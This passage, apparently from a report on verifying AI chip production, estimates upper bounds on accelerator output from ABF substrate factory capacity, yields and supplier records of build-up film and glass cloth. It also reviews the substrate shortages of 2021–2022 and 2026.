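A simple model from chip manufacturing gives a sense of how steep the fall could be. Suppose fatal defects land at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre in each build-up cycle. A substrate of area $A$ that goes through $n$ cycles then has a yield of

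$$Y = e^{-DAn}$$

The PC substrate in the table below has an area of 16 square centimetres and four cycles, so $An$ is 64. Rubin's substrate has an area of 91 square centimetres and eight cycles, so its $An$ is 728, or 11.4 times as much. Its yield would therefore be the PC yield raised to the power 11.4. The Blackwell column assumes seven cycles.

| Yield on PC substrates | Implied yield, Blackwell size | Implied yield, Rubin size |
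|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 98% | 87% | 79% |
| 95% | 71% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 30% |

A line that loses one PC substrate in twenty would lose almost half of its Rubin substrates. The model can be too pessimistic, because defects often cluster and several in one spot ruin only one substrate. It can also be too optimistic, because it leaves out warping. Circuit-board engineers use more flexible formulas. In the one from *Happy's Tech Talk*, yield falls exponentially with a design's complexity, and two coefficients describe the factory's capability. An inspector could fit such a formula to a few months of a plant's test records and predict the yield of a new design.

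Ibiden's president, Koji Kawashima, acknowledged in Yomiuri's *Ibiden Shifting Gears to Meet AI Demand, Says President* that warping also causes failures at the packaging plant. $Y$ should exclude those failures, because the substrate has already counted towards $R$. Subtracting assembly losses from $G$ would give a number that is no longer an upper bound on deliveries.

New designs could raise or lower yields. Some makers embed small components such as capacitors in the substrate, and Counterpoint Research warns that a single defective one means scrapping the entire package. If a substrate had 50 such components and each had a 0.1 percent chance of being defective, about 5 percent of substrates would have at least one bad one. Glass might keep substrates flatter. TrendForce's *Shinko Electric Advances 22-Layer Glass Substrates; Samsung Electronic Mechanics Faces Ramp-Up Uncertainty* (2026)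 cites a Korean newspaper's report that Shinko has built a 22-layer glass substrate and that glass is stiffer and deforms less in heat than conventional materials.

Yields usually improve as a maker gains experience with a design. A rise from 50 to 70 percent increases output by 40 percent without new machines, so an upper bound on output based on last year's yield could be too low this year. Unless inspectors can see current test records, they should assume a yield of 100 percent and accept a looser bound.

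### What one factory can make

The next table combines the positions inside a 10-millimetre border with three assumed yields.

| Good substrates per panel | 50% yield | 70% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Blackwell | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| PC processor | 72 | 101 | 130 |

The differences grow when layer count is included. If a line can do a million passes a year, with a yield of 90 percent on PC substrates and 70 percent on accelerator substrates, it could make 32.4 million PC substrates, 3.6 million Blackwell substrates or 1.75 million Rubin substrates. Each Rubin substrate takes as much of the line's time as 18.5 PC substrates.

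That is well above Counterpoint Research's estimate that an AI chip uses roughly ten times as much substrate material as a PC chip. But the tenfold figure is about right for the material in the finished product. Rubin's substrate has 5.7 times the area of the assumed PC substrate and twice as many build-up layers, so it contains 11.4 times as much material. For Blackwell, with seven layers a side, the ratio is 6.7. The gap between 11.4 and 18.5 comes from unused panel edges and faulty substrates, which take up machine time but are not shipped.

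The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of PC chip. Rubin's substrate would use 45 times as much material as a 20-millimetre substrate with four build-up layers a side, but only 3.7 times as much as a 70-millimetre one. This may explain why another published comparison looks so different. In a statement reposted by the hardware news site TechPowerUp, Samsung Electro-Mechanics describes data-centre substrates as ten times larger than standard computer substrates, with three times more layers. If the standard substrate is a 40-millimetre square, ten times its area would be 160 square centimetres, larger even than Rubin Ultra's. Applying the same multiples to a 30-millimetre square with six layers gives a substrate very close to Rubin's.

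So an analyst shouldn't use the tenfold figure to convert PC capacity into accelerator capacity. Dividing the 32.4 million PC substrates by ten would give 3.2 million Rubin substrates, nearly twice as many as the line could make. That is still a valid upper bound in this case, but for a large PC chip and a small accelerator, the same method could easily give an estimate that is too low.

### Which lines can switch to accelerators

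A laminator or plating bath handles the same panel whether the maker later cuts it into 144 PC substrates or 20 accelerator substrates. A line that makes accelerator substrates can therefore switch to PC substrates fairly easily. Converting a PC line to accelerator substrates is harder, because large substrates need thicker cores, better alignment across more layers, and flatness over a much wider area.

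| What the line makes now | Can it make accelerator substrates? |
|---|---|
| Large ABF substrates for servers and switches | Probably, once the chip designer approves them |
| Small ABF substrates for PCs | Only if its machines can handle the size and layer count |
| BT substrates, for phone and memory chips | Not without new machines and materials |

A factory that can build enough layers still can't make an accelerator substrate if its maximum size is too small. Kyocera's *Package Substrate Solutions* (2024) lists what the company's Ayabe plant can make in volume. The plant starts with nine build-up layers a side, which is enough for Rubin, but its maximum body size is 90 by 90 millimetres, and Rubin's substrate is 10 millimetres too long. Kyocera plans to raise the maximum to 115 and then 120 millimetres in later years, so an analyst counting Rubin capacity would have to leave Ayabe out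 until the upgrade.

The market also shows that makers can't freely shift capacity between types of substrate. According to Wang's *IC substrate market split*, Kinsus argued in August 2025 that the supply of both ABF and BT substrates still exceeded demand. The exception was ABF substrates with many layers, where AI servers were driving demand. If makers could easily have used their idle lines for these, the high end should have had a surplus too. Kinsus had an interest in how customers saw the market, but sellers don't usually gain by announcing a glut.

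New plants often start with easier products. DIGITIMES reported in April 2025 that LG Innotek's factory in Gumi, South Korea, would begin with substrates for PC processors and aim for servers later. An inspector's best estimate should at first assume that such a plant makes no accelerator substrates, but the upper bound should include the plant as soon as it has machines that can handle large substrates.

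Existing plants can add capacity for accelerator substrates by upgrading their lines, without expanding. KGI expects Nan Ya PCB to rely mainly on such upgrades from 2026 to 2028. Its capacity for large substrates might therefore rise while its total capacity in square metres barely changes, so tracking only the total would miss the increase.

Substrate makers can also convert factories that produce BT substrates, which use a different resin. KGI reports that Unimicron is adjusting its BT plants and lines to support ABF production, which cuts BT capacity by 15 percent in a year, and that other Taiwanese and Korean makers are doing the same. ABF and BT production mostly use different machines and chemicals, so converting a factory would save the time needed to construct a building but not the time needed to equip it.

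Machine deliveries are a useful warning sign. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, describes machines as the new constraint on supply. Customers have begun to pay for some of them. According to KGI, customers will fund most of the equipment that Kinsus adds in 2028 and 2029. Inspectors could use these customers' contracts to see which lines a maker has reserved for which chips.

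### A worked example from Shenzhen

Zhen Ding's Shenzhen plant shows how much the result of the conversion depends on which panel count is used. In 2025 the building had room for machines that could process 3.36 million panels a year at the build-up stage. The installed machines could process 1.05 million, and they processed 727,000. If the panels measure 510 by 515 millimetres, those figures correspond to about 880,000, 276,000 and 191,000 square metres.

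The table asks how many Rubin-size substrates the plant could have made if it had made nothing else.

| Capacity figure used | Passes per panel | Positions | Yield | Good substrates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full building, every pass counted as a finished panel | 1 | 25 | 100% | 84.0 |
| Installed machines, every pass counted as a finished panel | 1 | 25 | 100% | 26.3 |
| Installed machines | 8 | 25 | 100% | 3.3 |
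| Actual use | 8 | 20 | 70% | 1.3 |
| Actual use | 9 | 20 | 50% | 0.8 |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest, but most of that gap comes from misreading the capacity figure. If the plant counts passes, defensible totals for 2025 range from 0.8 million to 3.3 million substrates. The plant bases its capacity on 28 production days a month, so running every day of the year would raise the upper bound by about 9 percent, to 3.6 million.

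The full-building figure is still useful because it shows inspectors how far the plant could expand without new construction, which matters if a treaty lasts for several years. Ibiden similarly planned to open its new factory in Gifu Prefecture at 25 percent of capacity in late 2025 and reach 50 percent by March 2026, and was still discussing when to add the other half (Taipei Times, 2024). An analyst who used the full capacity for the opening months would have overestimated the factory's output by a factor of four.

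### From one plant to the world

The Shenzhen figures can be scaled up very roughly to a world total using KGI's capacity shares. KGI gave Zhen Ding about 2 percent of the world's ABF capacity in 2025. If the plant's 1.05 million passes were 2 percent, world capacity would be 52.5 million passes. The 2 percent is rounded, so the actual share could be from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, which would put the total between 42 and 70 million.

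| Input for 2025 | Widest | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity, million passes | 70 | 42 |
| Share of capacity in use | 100% | 84% |
| Share of that used for AI | 100% | 21% |
| Passes per panel | 8 | 9 |
| Positions per panel | 25 | 20 |
| Yield | 100% | 50% |
| Good Rubin-size substrates, millions | 219 | 8 |

The 84 percent is KGI's ratio of demand to supply for 2025, and the 21 percent is HSBC's estimate of AI's share of demand. The broadest total assumes that every ABF line in the world could make Rubin's substrate. That is clearly untrue, but an inspector would need to know what each plant can make before lowering the total.

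The share of capacity devoted to AI changes the world total most, by a factor of almost five. Yield changes it by a factor of two, and the uncertainty about Zhen Ding's share by a factor of 1.7. Positions, passes and idle time each change it by 25 percent or less. For a single plant, the most important input is what the owner means by "panels", since confusing passes with finished panels changes the answer eight- or ninefold. An inspector with time for only a few questions should ask about the AI share and the meaning of "panels" before trying to determine the yield.

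### How errors show up

An analyst can test the method by comparing its result for a past year with known sales. Most accelerators in 2025 were Blackwell-size or smaller, so a fair test for that year uses 36 positions and, as before, assumes seven passes. With 52.5 million passes, 84 percent of capacity in use, KGI's 22 percent share for AI and a 70 percent yield, the world would have made about 35 million accelerator substrates. The scale on KGI's chart of accelerator shipments ends at 35 million for 2028, and KGI's growth rates then imply no more than about 13 million in 2025.

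The estimate is therefore at least 2.6 times too high. Yield alone could explain the gap only if it were about 27 percent, which is implausibly low for products that were shipping in volume. Other possible explanations are that KGI's AI category includes the ordinary processors and other chips in AI servers, and that Zhen Ding has more than 2 percent of world capacity. Layer counts make the gap harder to explain, because AI substrates have more layers than most, so their share of passes should be higher than their share of area. An analyst would have to recheck the capacity data before using the estimate.

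Calculating the yield implied by a single plant's reported panels and shipments can expose errors. Suppose a maker reports 100,000 finished panels and ships 2.3 million Rubin substrates. With 20 positions per panel, the yield would be 115 percent, which is impossible. The maker may have rotated some pieces to fit 24 on each panel, for a yield of 96 percent, or used 600-millimetre panels with 30 positions, for a yield of 77 percent. It may also have sold old stock or hidden some panels. Inspectors could rule out the innocent explanations by measuring a panel and checking warehouse records.

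A very low implied yield, such as the 17 percent at Shenzhen, usually means that the analyst has counted too many panels. A plant that spent half its time on switch substrates would produce a smaller error of the same kind. Sudden changes in implied yield are also suspicious. A jump from 60 to 90 percent in one quarter would more likely come from a change in the plant's product mix than from a manufacturing breakthrough.

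An estimate can match known sales even when its inputs are wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, a panel with 25 positions and a yield of 56 percent gives 14 good substrates, as does one with 20 positions and a yield of 70 percent. If the yield rose to 90 percent, the first panel would give 22 or 23 good substrates and the second would give 18. A visitor to the plant could find out which input is right by counting the positions on a panel before it is cut.

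## Checking the count against film and glass cloth

A substrate maker can misreport how many panels it started, but it can't add build-up layers without film. Almost all of this film comes from one company, which keeps its own record of deliveries. Those deliveries limit how many substrates the maker can have produced. The glass cloth in the core sets a similar but looser limit.

### The two suppliers

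Ajinomoto's investor slides (2024) put its share of the film market at 95 percent. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a digest of a later briefing, puts it at over 95 percent. Palliser Capital's *味の素の価値の最大化* (2026) puts the share for AI data-centre chips at about 100 percent. Palliser, an investment firm, was urging Ajinomoto to raise its film prices, so it had a reason to stress the company's dominance.

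Ajinomoto sells the film to substrate makers, not directly to chip companies, Diamond Online reports, so its sales ledger nearly lists every plant in the world that makes high-end substrates. The ledger may also show what each plant makes. Quartr says Ajinomoto develops film for each customer, and Palliser describes one family, called GL, as the standard for AI processors. An inspector who could count only GL film would exclude some of the PC substrates.

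Nittobo, a Japanese glass-fibre company, has around 90 percent of the market for glass cloth in semiconductor materials, according to DIGITIMES. Nittobo's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report, says the company makes both the yarn and the cloth and expects rivals in Japan and abroad to catch up technically. One of them, Asahi Kasei, announced its entry into the market in April 2026.

### How much film a substrate takes

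The film needed for each good substrate is

$$f = \frac{A_p \times L}{k \times Y}$$

where $A_p$ is the area of the panel, $L$ is the number of film layers, and $k$ and $Y$ are again the positions per panel and the yield. A 20-layer substrate, or 9-2-9, needs 18 layers of film. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres has an area of 0.263 square metres and takes 4.73 square metres of film. With 20 positions and an assumed yield of 70 percent, each good substrate has used about 0.34 square metres.

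Published figures support most of these inputs. Ajinomoto's slides also show 18 film layers in a high-performance substrate, compared with six in a PC substrate. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) cites a Korean broker's estimate that a 515-millimetre square panel gives 20 substrates of 100 square centimetres, each slightly larger than Rubin's. The yield is the weakest input. Palliser puts it at about 80 percent for large substrates with many layers, which would lower the film per good substrate to 0.30 square metres.

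The next table applies the formula to four Nvidia accelerators, using KGI's dimensions and a 10-millimetre border. The layer counts come from Palliser, except for Rubin's, which is the higher of KGI's two figures.

| Substrate | Film layers | Positions | Film used per good substrate at 70% yield (m²) | Film in the finished piece (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 72 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Blackwell | 12 | 36 | 0.13 | 0.073 |
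| Rubin | 18 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.164 |
| Rubin Ultra | 16 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.190 |

The last column is the substrate's area multiplied by its number of film layers. It doesn't depend on panel size or yield, and no maker can use less film than this. For Rubin, it is only about half of the film the plant uses; the rest ends up in panel edges and rejected pieces.

Palliser's chip comparison lists the area of Rubin Ultra's substrate as 13.3 times that of a PC processor's, but the dimensions in the same table give a multiple of 7.3. The larger figure roughly matches area times layer count, so multiplying it by layer count again would count the layers twice.

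### From film deliveries to an upper bound

Let $F_0$ be the film a maker holds at the start of the year, including film already on half-built panels, and let $F$ be the film it receives during the year. The number of good substrates it can finish is then

$$G \le \frac{F_0 + F}{f_{\min}}$$

where $f_{\min}$ is the least film that any accelerator substrate in the count could use. Suppose a hypothetical maker has 500,000 square metres in total and makes only Rubin substrates.

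| What the inspector assumes | Film per substrate (m²) | Substrates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 positions, 70% yield | 0.338 | 1.5 |
| 20 positions, 100% yield | 0.236 | 2.1 |
| Only the film in the finished piece | 0.164 | 3.1 |

The first row is a best estimate, and the other two are upper bounds. Calculating the second row requires a visit to count the positions on a panel, while calculating the third requires only a finished substrate. If the first row is correct, the second row is 1.4 times the true value and the third is 2.1 times.

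The slack grows when the maker has other products. Based on interviews with industry experts, Palliser expects AI servers and other high-end computing to account for 45 percent of film sales in the fiscal year to March 2027. Treating all film as accelerator film would multiply the slack by at least 2.2, and probably more, because film for AI substrates tends to cost more per square metre.

Ajinomoto reports on the film to investors in yen, not square metres. In its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Ajinomoto said that sales of functional materials, which include the film, rose 50 percent from a year earlier. It credited both volume and price, with a shift towards more valuable grades, so the area of film sold must have grown by less than 50 percent.

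PolicyRisk's *Ajinomoto Fine-Techno*, an online supply-chain profile of Ajinomoto's film subsidiary, gives a capacity of about 10 million square metres a year but cites no source, so the figure is useful only as an illustration. That much film could make at most 61 million Rubin-size substrates, compared with 219 million in the broadest estimate from factory capacity.

PolicyRisk's film figure also allows a rough test of the world estimate scaled up from Zhen Ding's Shenzhen plant, which put 2025 capacity at 52.5 million build-up passes, with 84 percent in use. Each pass takes two sheets of film, or 0.53 square metres, so the world's makers would have needed about 23 million square metres, 2.3 times PolicyRisk's figure. A comparison with accelerator shipments had already shown the same estimate to be at least 2.6 times too high. These two independent checks suggest that the number of passes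 is too high, perhaps because Zhen Ding has closer to 5 percent of world capacity than 2. PolicyRisk's figure is unsourced, so an inspector would still need to confirm this.

### Why glass cloth tells an inspector less

The formula for glass cloth is the same, with sheets of cloth in the core in place of film layers. Suppose a core one millimetre thick contains ten sheets. Each good Rubin substrate would then use about 0.19 square metres of cloth, again with 20 positions and a 70 percent yield. With five thicker sheets, it would use 0.09. An inspector who knew only the area of cloth delivered could therefore get the substrate count wrong by a factor of two. Weighing the glass would remove most of this error.

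Other products use the same cloth, which is a larger problem. TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* reports that AI smartphones are increasing demand for thin glass cloth, and that Nittobo expects growth in T-glass for both servers and edge devices, which run AI locally. Phone and memory chips sit on BT substrates, which an accelerator count should exclude.

Cloth also passes through an extra company. Nittobo's customers include laminate makers, which combine cloth with resin and copper foil and sell the resulting sheets to substrate makers. An inspector therefore couldn't tell from Nittobo's ledger which substrate plant received the cloth, and would also have to measure each laminate maker's stock.

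Nittobo reports its output in yen, so the published figure cannot replace a count in square metres. Its securities report puts production of electronic materials at 61.2 billion yen for the year to March 2026, 23.6 percent more than the year before. That total combines T-glass with low-loss cloth for circuit boards, and part of the increase came from a 20 percent price rise in August 2025. Nittobo is also developing a cloth called Vlex that expands even less than T-glass, and an inspector who tracked only T-glass would miss substrates made with it.

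### When film and substrate counts disagree

Suppose a maker declares 1.4 million good Rubin substrates from 100,000 panels. At 4.73 square metres per panel, it should have used about 473,000 square metres of film.

If the seller's records show deliveries of 540,000 square metres, the extra 67,000 would be enough for another 200,000 good substrates. The maker may have hidden those substrates, but it may instead have stored the film or used it for trial runs or other products. Trimmed roll ends and expired film also account for some of the surplus. The inspector can ask to see the unused rolls and the disposal records. An honest maker should be able to account for most of the surplus within a day or two.

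A shortfall is harder to explain. The 1.4 million finished substrates alone contain 229,000 square metres of film. If the maker had only 200,000 square metres, including opening stock, the declaration would be false whatever the yield or panel layout. Either some film is missing from the records, perhaps because it came from a rival supplier, or the substrates are smaller or have fewer layers than the maker says.

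A maker can hide output by understating its yield, so the two counts can agree even when the declared output is too low. If the true yield were 80 percent, the same 100,000 panels would have given 1.6 million good substrates. The maker could declare 1.4 million, hide 200,000, and still match the film records. But it would have only 400,000 rejects, when its declared yield implies 600,000. Counting or weighing rejects before they go to a recycler would expose the difference, although the maker could add scrap from other products to make up the weight.

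Stored film matters less over time than a stockpile of finished substrates, because it expires. The resin in build-up film ships only partly cured so that it can flow and bond to the panel, and it slowly hardens even in cold storage. An inspector should take the actual expiry date from the label on the roll. If film lasted six months, for example, a maker with steady deliveries could start a year with at most half a year's supply of usable film. Not knowing the opening stock would then raise the bound by up to 50 percent for one year, but by only up to 10 percent for a five-year period.

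Cost would not prevent hoarding. Palliser estimates that a Blackwell accelerator sells for $30,000 to $40,000 and that film accounts for less than 0.1 percent of that price. Enough film for a million accelerators would therefore cost less than $40 million, and a state planning to cheat could easily afford to let some of it expire.

### Planned expansions

Both companies are adding capacity, but Nittobo plans to grow much faster.

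| Supplier | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | Raise film capacity by 50% | By 2030 |
| Ajinomoto | Open a third film plant, in Gifu Prefecture | 2032 |
| Nittobo | Up to triple T-glass cloth output with new lines in Fukushima | Supply from July 2027 |
| Nittobo | Double capacity in Taiwan from its 2025 level | By March 2028 |
| Nittobo | Raise T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level | By fiscal 2029 |

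The 50 percent figure comes from a Nikkei report, cited by TrendForce, that put the investment at 25 billion yen or more. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) says construction in Gifu will begin in 2028. Until the new plant opens, production will depend on the existing sites in Kawasaki and Gunma.

Ajinomoto may be able to increase output without building anything. Quartr reports that it could move from one shift to several, so an upper bound based on one shift could be far too low. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reports that the company said in June 2026 that it could meet demand through 2030, while Song reported in August that its lines were almost full. Both might be true, because lines that are full on one shift can still have room for a second. An inspector would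 need the shift schedule as well as the number of machines.

According to a footnote in Nittobo's securities report, output at Fukushima would reach about three times the current level if all the new capacity went to T-glass cloth for advanced logic chips. The lines can evidently make other cloth too, so threefold is the maximum. *供給確保計画の概要* (Japan's economy ministry, 2025) describes a subsidised project at Fukushima that would raise capacity for this cloth by about 200 percent, which would also roughly triple it. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that Nittobo announced another 20 billion yen of investment and the 3.6-fold target in November 2026.

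If both companies meet these targets and Ajinomoto adds no shifts, film is likely to become the tighter limit. Larger substrates will also use more film. Song reports that the substrates for AI chips due in 2028, such as Nvidia's Feynman, may have three to five times the area of those for chips released in 2026. At the same layer count and yield, 50 percent more film would then be enough for fewer accelerator substrates than before. Inspectors should recalculate $f_{\min}$ for each new chip, but an upper bound must use the old value as long as makers can still produce the smaller design.

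### Whether two suppliers make the check easier

Auditing Ajinomoto takes much less work than visiting every substrate plant, and it is a better way to find undeclared plants because they would need regular film deliveries. An operator could hide a plant only with Ajinomoto's help or with film from another supplier. The audit would miss film bought from rivals such as Sekisui, which sell a similar product, and Chinese substrate makers have more reason to buy from them now that Ajinomoto has reportedly cut its supply to China by 30 percent (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*).

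Even at Ajinomoto, the audit would involve more than two factories. The company makes the varnish, the liquid resin mixture that becomes the film, but according to Quartr, it outsources the other steps. If inspectors knew the thickness of each grade, they could measure the varnish at Ajinomoto's own plants and compare it with the film that contractors ship. They should also settle who will keep the old sales records, because Ajinomoto plans to absorb its film subsidiary in April 2027.

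Glass cloth weaving is becoming less concentrated. TrendForce reports that Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics will weave 20 percent of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027. Yarn might be easier to count than cloth, but it is even further removed from a finished substrate.

Film records can help inspectors decide which plants to visit first. Inspectors could compare each plant's film deliveries with its declared output and start with the plants where the gap is largest. They could then visit a few others at random, since a plant that understates its yield may show no gap. An accurate count of accelerators still requires plant visits, because the same film could go into a server processor's substrate or an accelerator's, and only the plant's records show which.

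## What the shortages of 2021–2022 and 2026 showed

Chip companies wanted more ABF substrates than manufacturers could supply in 2021–2022 and again in 2026. PCs and servers led demand in the first shortage, and AI led it in the second. Both shortages give some idea of how much substrate supply limits chip output, and how far factories can exceed their stated capacity when customers badly need more.

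### Plenty of silicon, too few substrates

Wu and Mochizuki (2021), in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%*, trace the first shortage to substrate makers' cautious expansion after they lost money in past slumps. Sales of ABF substrates surged with the internet boom of the early 2000s, then fell late in the decade as smartphones began to replace PCs. Demand recovered from about 2018, when countries started building 5G networks. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in April 2021 that the industry had invested too little in substrates.

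The pandemic then raised demand for PCs, gaming cards and cloud services at once. Intel executive Michelle Johnston Holthaus said the industry was shipping more than a million PCs a day (transcribed in Cutress, 2021, *Intel’s Chief Revenue Officer*). Intel had doubled its silicon capacity and had plenty of dies, but Holthaus named substrates, Wi-Fi components and display panels as the new bottlenecks.

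In July 2021 Intel warned that revenue from PC chips would fall from the previous quarter because of shortages of substrates and other components. A missing display panel or Wi-Fi module can stop a laptop from shipping, but only the missing substrates could stop Intel from packaging processors. Intel had more silicon than ever, and the extra dies didn't become processors until substrates arrived. This supports the inequality $N \le S_0 + R$ about as directly as an outsider could hope.

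AMD, by contrast, couldn't get enough silicon from its manufacturers, and its packaging partners lacked capacity too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel Invest in Substrate Production to Fight Shortages*. A few million more substrates would have helped AMD less than Intel, so analysts need to identify which company a shortage is limiting.

By September 2021 Broadcom was telling customers that the lead time for its main router chips would rise from 63 weeks to 70 because substrates were scarce, a person familiar with the matter told Wu and Mochizuki. Suppliers of car chips struggled to get priority because they had less bargaining power than companies like Intel. Substrates cost from about 50 cents to more than $20 each, and those for premium server processors cost the most. An analyst at one brokerage thought Nan Ya PCB could charge 35 percent more in 2022.

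Almost everyone expected the shortage to last. Unimicron said in July 2021 that it had allocated most of its ABF capacity to customers up to 2025. Nan Ya PCB planned to raise its capacity to 40 percent above the 2020 level by 2023, and its spokesman expected demand to exceed supply until then. Others in the industry thought supplies would stay tight until at least 2025.

Analysts at Citigroup forecast that ABF substrate supply would grow 16 percent a year through 2024 and demand 18 to 19 percent. Over three years, demand would outgrow supply by only 5 to 8 percent, so a fairly small fall in demand would turn the shortage into a surplus.

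### How Intel got more from the same factories

Intel's processors have capacitors, small components that steady the voltage, on both sides of the substrate. For years Intel attached the capacitors on one side and relied on its substrate suppliers to attach the rest. In May 2021 its assembly factory in Vietnam began attaching both sets, according to a company statement in AIwire's *Intel Taps Factory Network to Overcome Substrate Shortages* (2022). The factory had to set aside floor space, buy some machines and modify others, but the change did not require a new substrate plant.

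Intel said the change freed capacity at the suppliers and brought it millions of additional units and more than $2 billion in revenue over the following year. If the extra processors sold for $100 to $400 each, $2 billion would equal 5 to 20 million processors. At a million PCs a day, that is between 1 and 6 percent of a year's PCs, a small share of the market.

It has awkward implications for anyone who uses nameplate capacity as a ceiling. A factory's output depends on its slowest step. If step $i$ can handle $c_i$ substrates a month, the factory can ship

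$$C = \min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m)$$

Suppose a plant can build a million substrates a month but can attach capacitors to only 800,000. Its nameplate capacity is 800,000. If a customer takes over attaching the capacitors, the plant can ship a million, 25 percent more, without buying any machines. An inspector who had used 800,000 as the upper bound would have set it too low.

It is safer to base a production ceiling only on steps that a substrate maker can't easily outsource. Build-up is probably the best choice, because the layers are added one on top of another and moving half-built panels between companies would be slow and risky. Capacitor attachment and final testing are easier to move. A count of deliveries avoids this problem, because each of Intel's extra processors still needed one substrate, which a supplier's shipping records would have included.

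However, the inspector would have to count bare substrates as well as finished ones. The change also made a substrate less specific to one product. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Innovative Substrate Shortage Solution Made It $2 Billion in 2021* explains that Intel previously had to order separate stocks for different chips, since each needed its own arrangement of capacitors, and couldn't use one stock when another ran out. If an accelerator and another chip ever shared a bare design, an inspector could no longer tell from the part number alone which chip the maker had supplied substrates for.

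Moving capacitor attachment elsewhere would probably add less output for accelerators, because their substrates have more layers, which makes build-up more likely to be the slowest step. In that case, the move would free some workers and floor space but hardly any time on the build-up machines.

### From shortage to glut

The surplus came two years earlier than many expected. Stockopedia's *Unimicron Technology Income Statement* shows how quickly conditions changed at Unimicron, though the figures cover the whole company, including its ordinary circuit boards.

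| Unimicron, NT$ billion | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 104.6 | 140.5 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 131.2 |
| Operating costs | 91.6 | 102.3 | 92.3 | 110.5 | 125.3 |
| Operating profit | 13.0 | 38.2 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gross margin, percent | 23 | 36 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Revenue rose 34 percent in 2022, but operating costs rose only 12 percent. Making a third more substrates should have required much more material and labour than that increase would cover, so most of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices or a shift to more expensive products. In 2023, revenue fell 26 percent, while costs fell 10 percent.

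Unimicron's operating profit kept falling as sales recovered. In 2024 revenue grew 11 percent but costs grew 20 percent, and operating profit dropped to about an eighth of its 2022 level. Depreciation on factories planned during the shortage may explain part of the decline, since a company records that expense whether or not it uses the new capacity.

Nan Ya PCB did worse, with revenue falling 34.6 percent in 2023 and another 23.6 percent in 2024, according to Quartr's *Nan Ya Printed Circuit Board (8046) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025). Its 2024 revenue was half the 2022 level. From 2023 to 2024, its gross margin fell from 19 percent to 1 percent, and an operating profit of NT$6.3 billion became a loss of NT$1.3 billion.

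If Nan Ya PCB had run its plants at full capacity in 2022, and its prices and capacity had then stayed the same, half its capacity would have been idle in 2024. Idle machines alone would have made an upper bound based on nameplate capacity twice the true output. The idle share would be smaller if prices fell and larger if the company added production lines. Either way, a capacity bound that is fairly accurate in a boom can become very loose within two years.

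Accelerators were scarce during much of this ABF glut, but the bottlenecks were CoWoS packaging and HBM, so spare ABF capacity did not increase accelerator output. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA* reported that TSMC expected to take a year and a half to clear its packaging backlog.

Quartr attributes Nan Ya PCB's decline mainly to inventory corrections in telecoms and consumer electronics, where customers had bought more than they needed and were using up their stock. Some of that stock may have been finished chips or devices. But if any of it was substrates, deliveries in 2022 exceeded what that year's chip output required, and packaging plants could make more chips in 2023 than that year's deliveries alone would have allowed.

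A hypothetical packaging plant starts 2022 with no substrates, receives 120,000 and mounts modules on 100,000 of them. In 2023 it receives only 60,000 but mounts 75,000 modules by drawing on the 20,000 substrates left over. An inspector who counted only deliveries would wrongly put the limit for 2023 at 60,000 modules. Including the opening stock gives a correct limit of 80,000, which is close to the 75,000 actually mounted. Inspectors should therefore check opening stock especially carefully in the first year after a shortage.

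The glut also showed that reserved capacity is poor evidence of future output. Unimicron had allocated most of its ABF capacity up to 2025, but its 2025 revenue was 7 percent lower than in 2022. Customers can renegotiate, delay or take less than they reserved.

### The shortage that began in 2026

ABF demand overtook supply in the first half of 2026, driven by processors, graphics chips and custom AI chips, according to DIGITIMES's *AI客戶不只搶料、更要搶產能 ABF載板缺口看至2028* (2026). For 2025, KGI had still put demand at only 84 percent of supply, although substrates with many layers were already harder to get than that average suggested. Wang reported in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (2026) that by June makers could see orders two to three years ahead, and that Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB had restarted their expansion plans.

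Forecasters expect the gap to grow. KGI's broker report projects that it will widen in 2027 and 2028, and Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, says the same of high-end substrates. DIGITIMES's *關鍵材料短缺且設備交期拉長 高階ABF載板2027年缺口恐達4成* (2026) forecasts that demand for high-end ABF substrates will reach 213,600 square metres in 2027, and that the shortfall could be 40 percent because of scarce materials and long waits for equipment.

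The table converts those figures into numbers of substrates for both possible meanings of a 40 percent gap, assuming that the area refers to finished pieces.

| Forecast for 2027 | Area (m²) | Rubin-size substrates (millions) | Blackwell-size substrates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 213,600 | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| Supply, if demand is 40% above it | 152,600 | 16.8 | 25.0 |
| Supply, if it is 40% below demand | 128,200 | 14.1 | 21.0 |

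These estimates rest on a forecast and are not upper bounds. "High-end" may also include server processors and switch chips, which would leave fewer substrates for accelerators. Still, 14 to 25 million is far below the 219 million that the broadest calculation from factory capacity gave for 2025, and it is the same order of magnitude as published figures for accelerator shipments.

The forecast also helps clarify what Zhen Ding's Shenzhen plant counts as a panel. If the 727,000 panels it reported for 2025 were finished panels, they would cover 191,000 square metres, or 89 percent of forecast world demand for high-end substrates in 2027. A plant with a few percent of world capacity can't plausibly make that much. The better explanation is still that the plant counts a panel each time it passes through build-up.

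### Customers pay for the new lines
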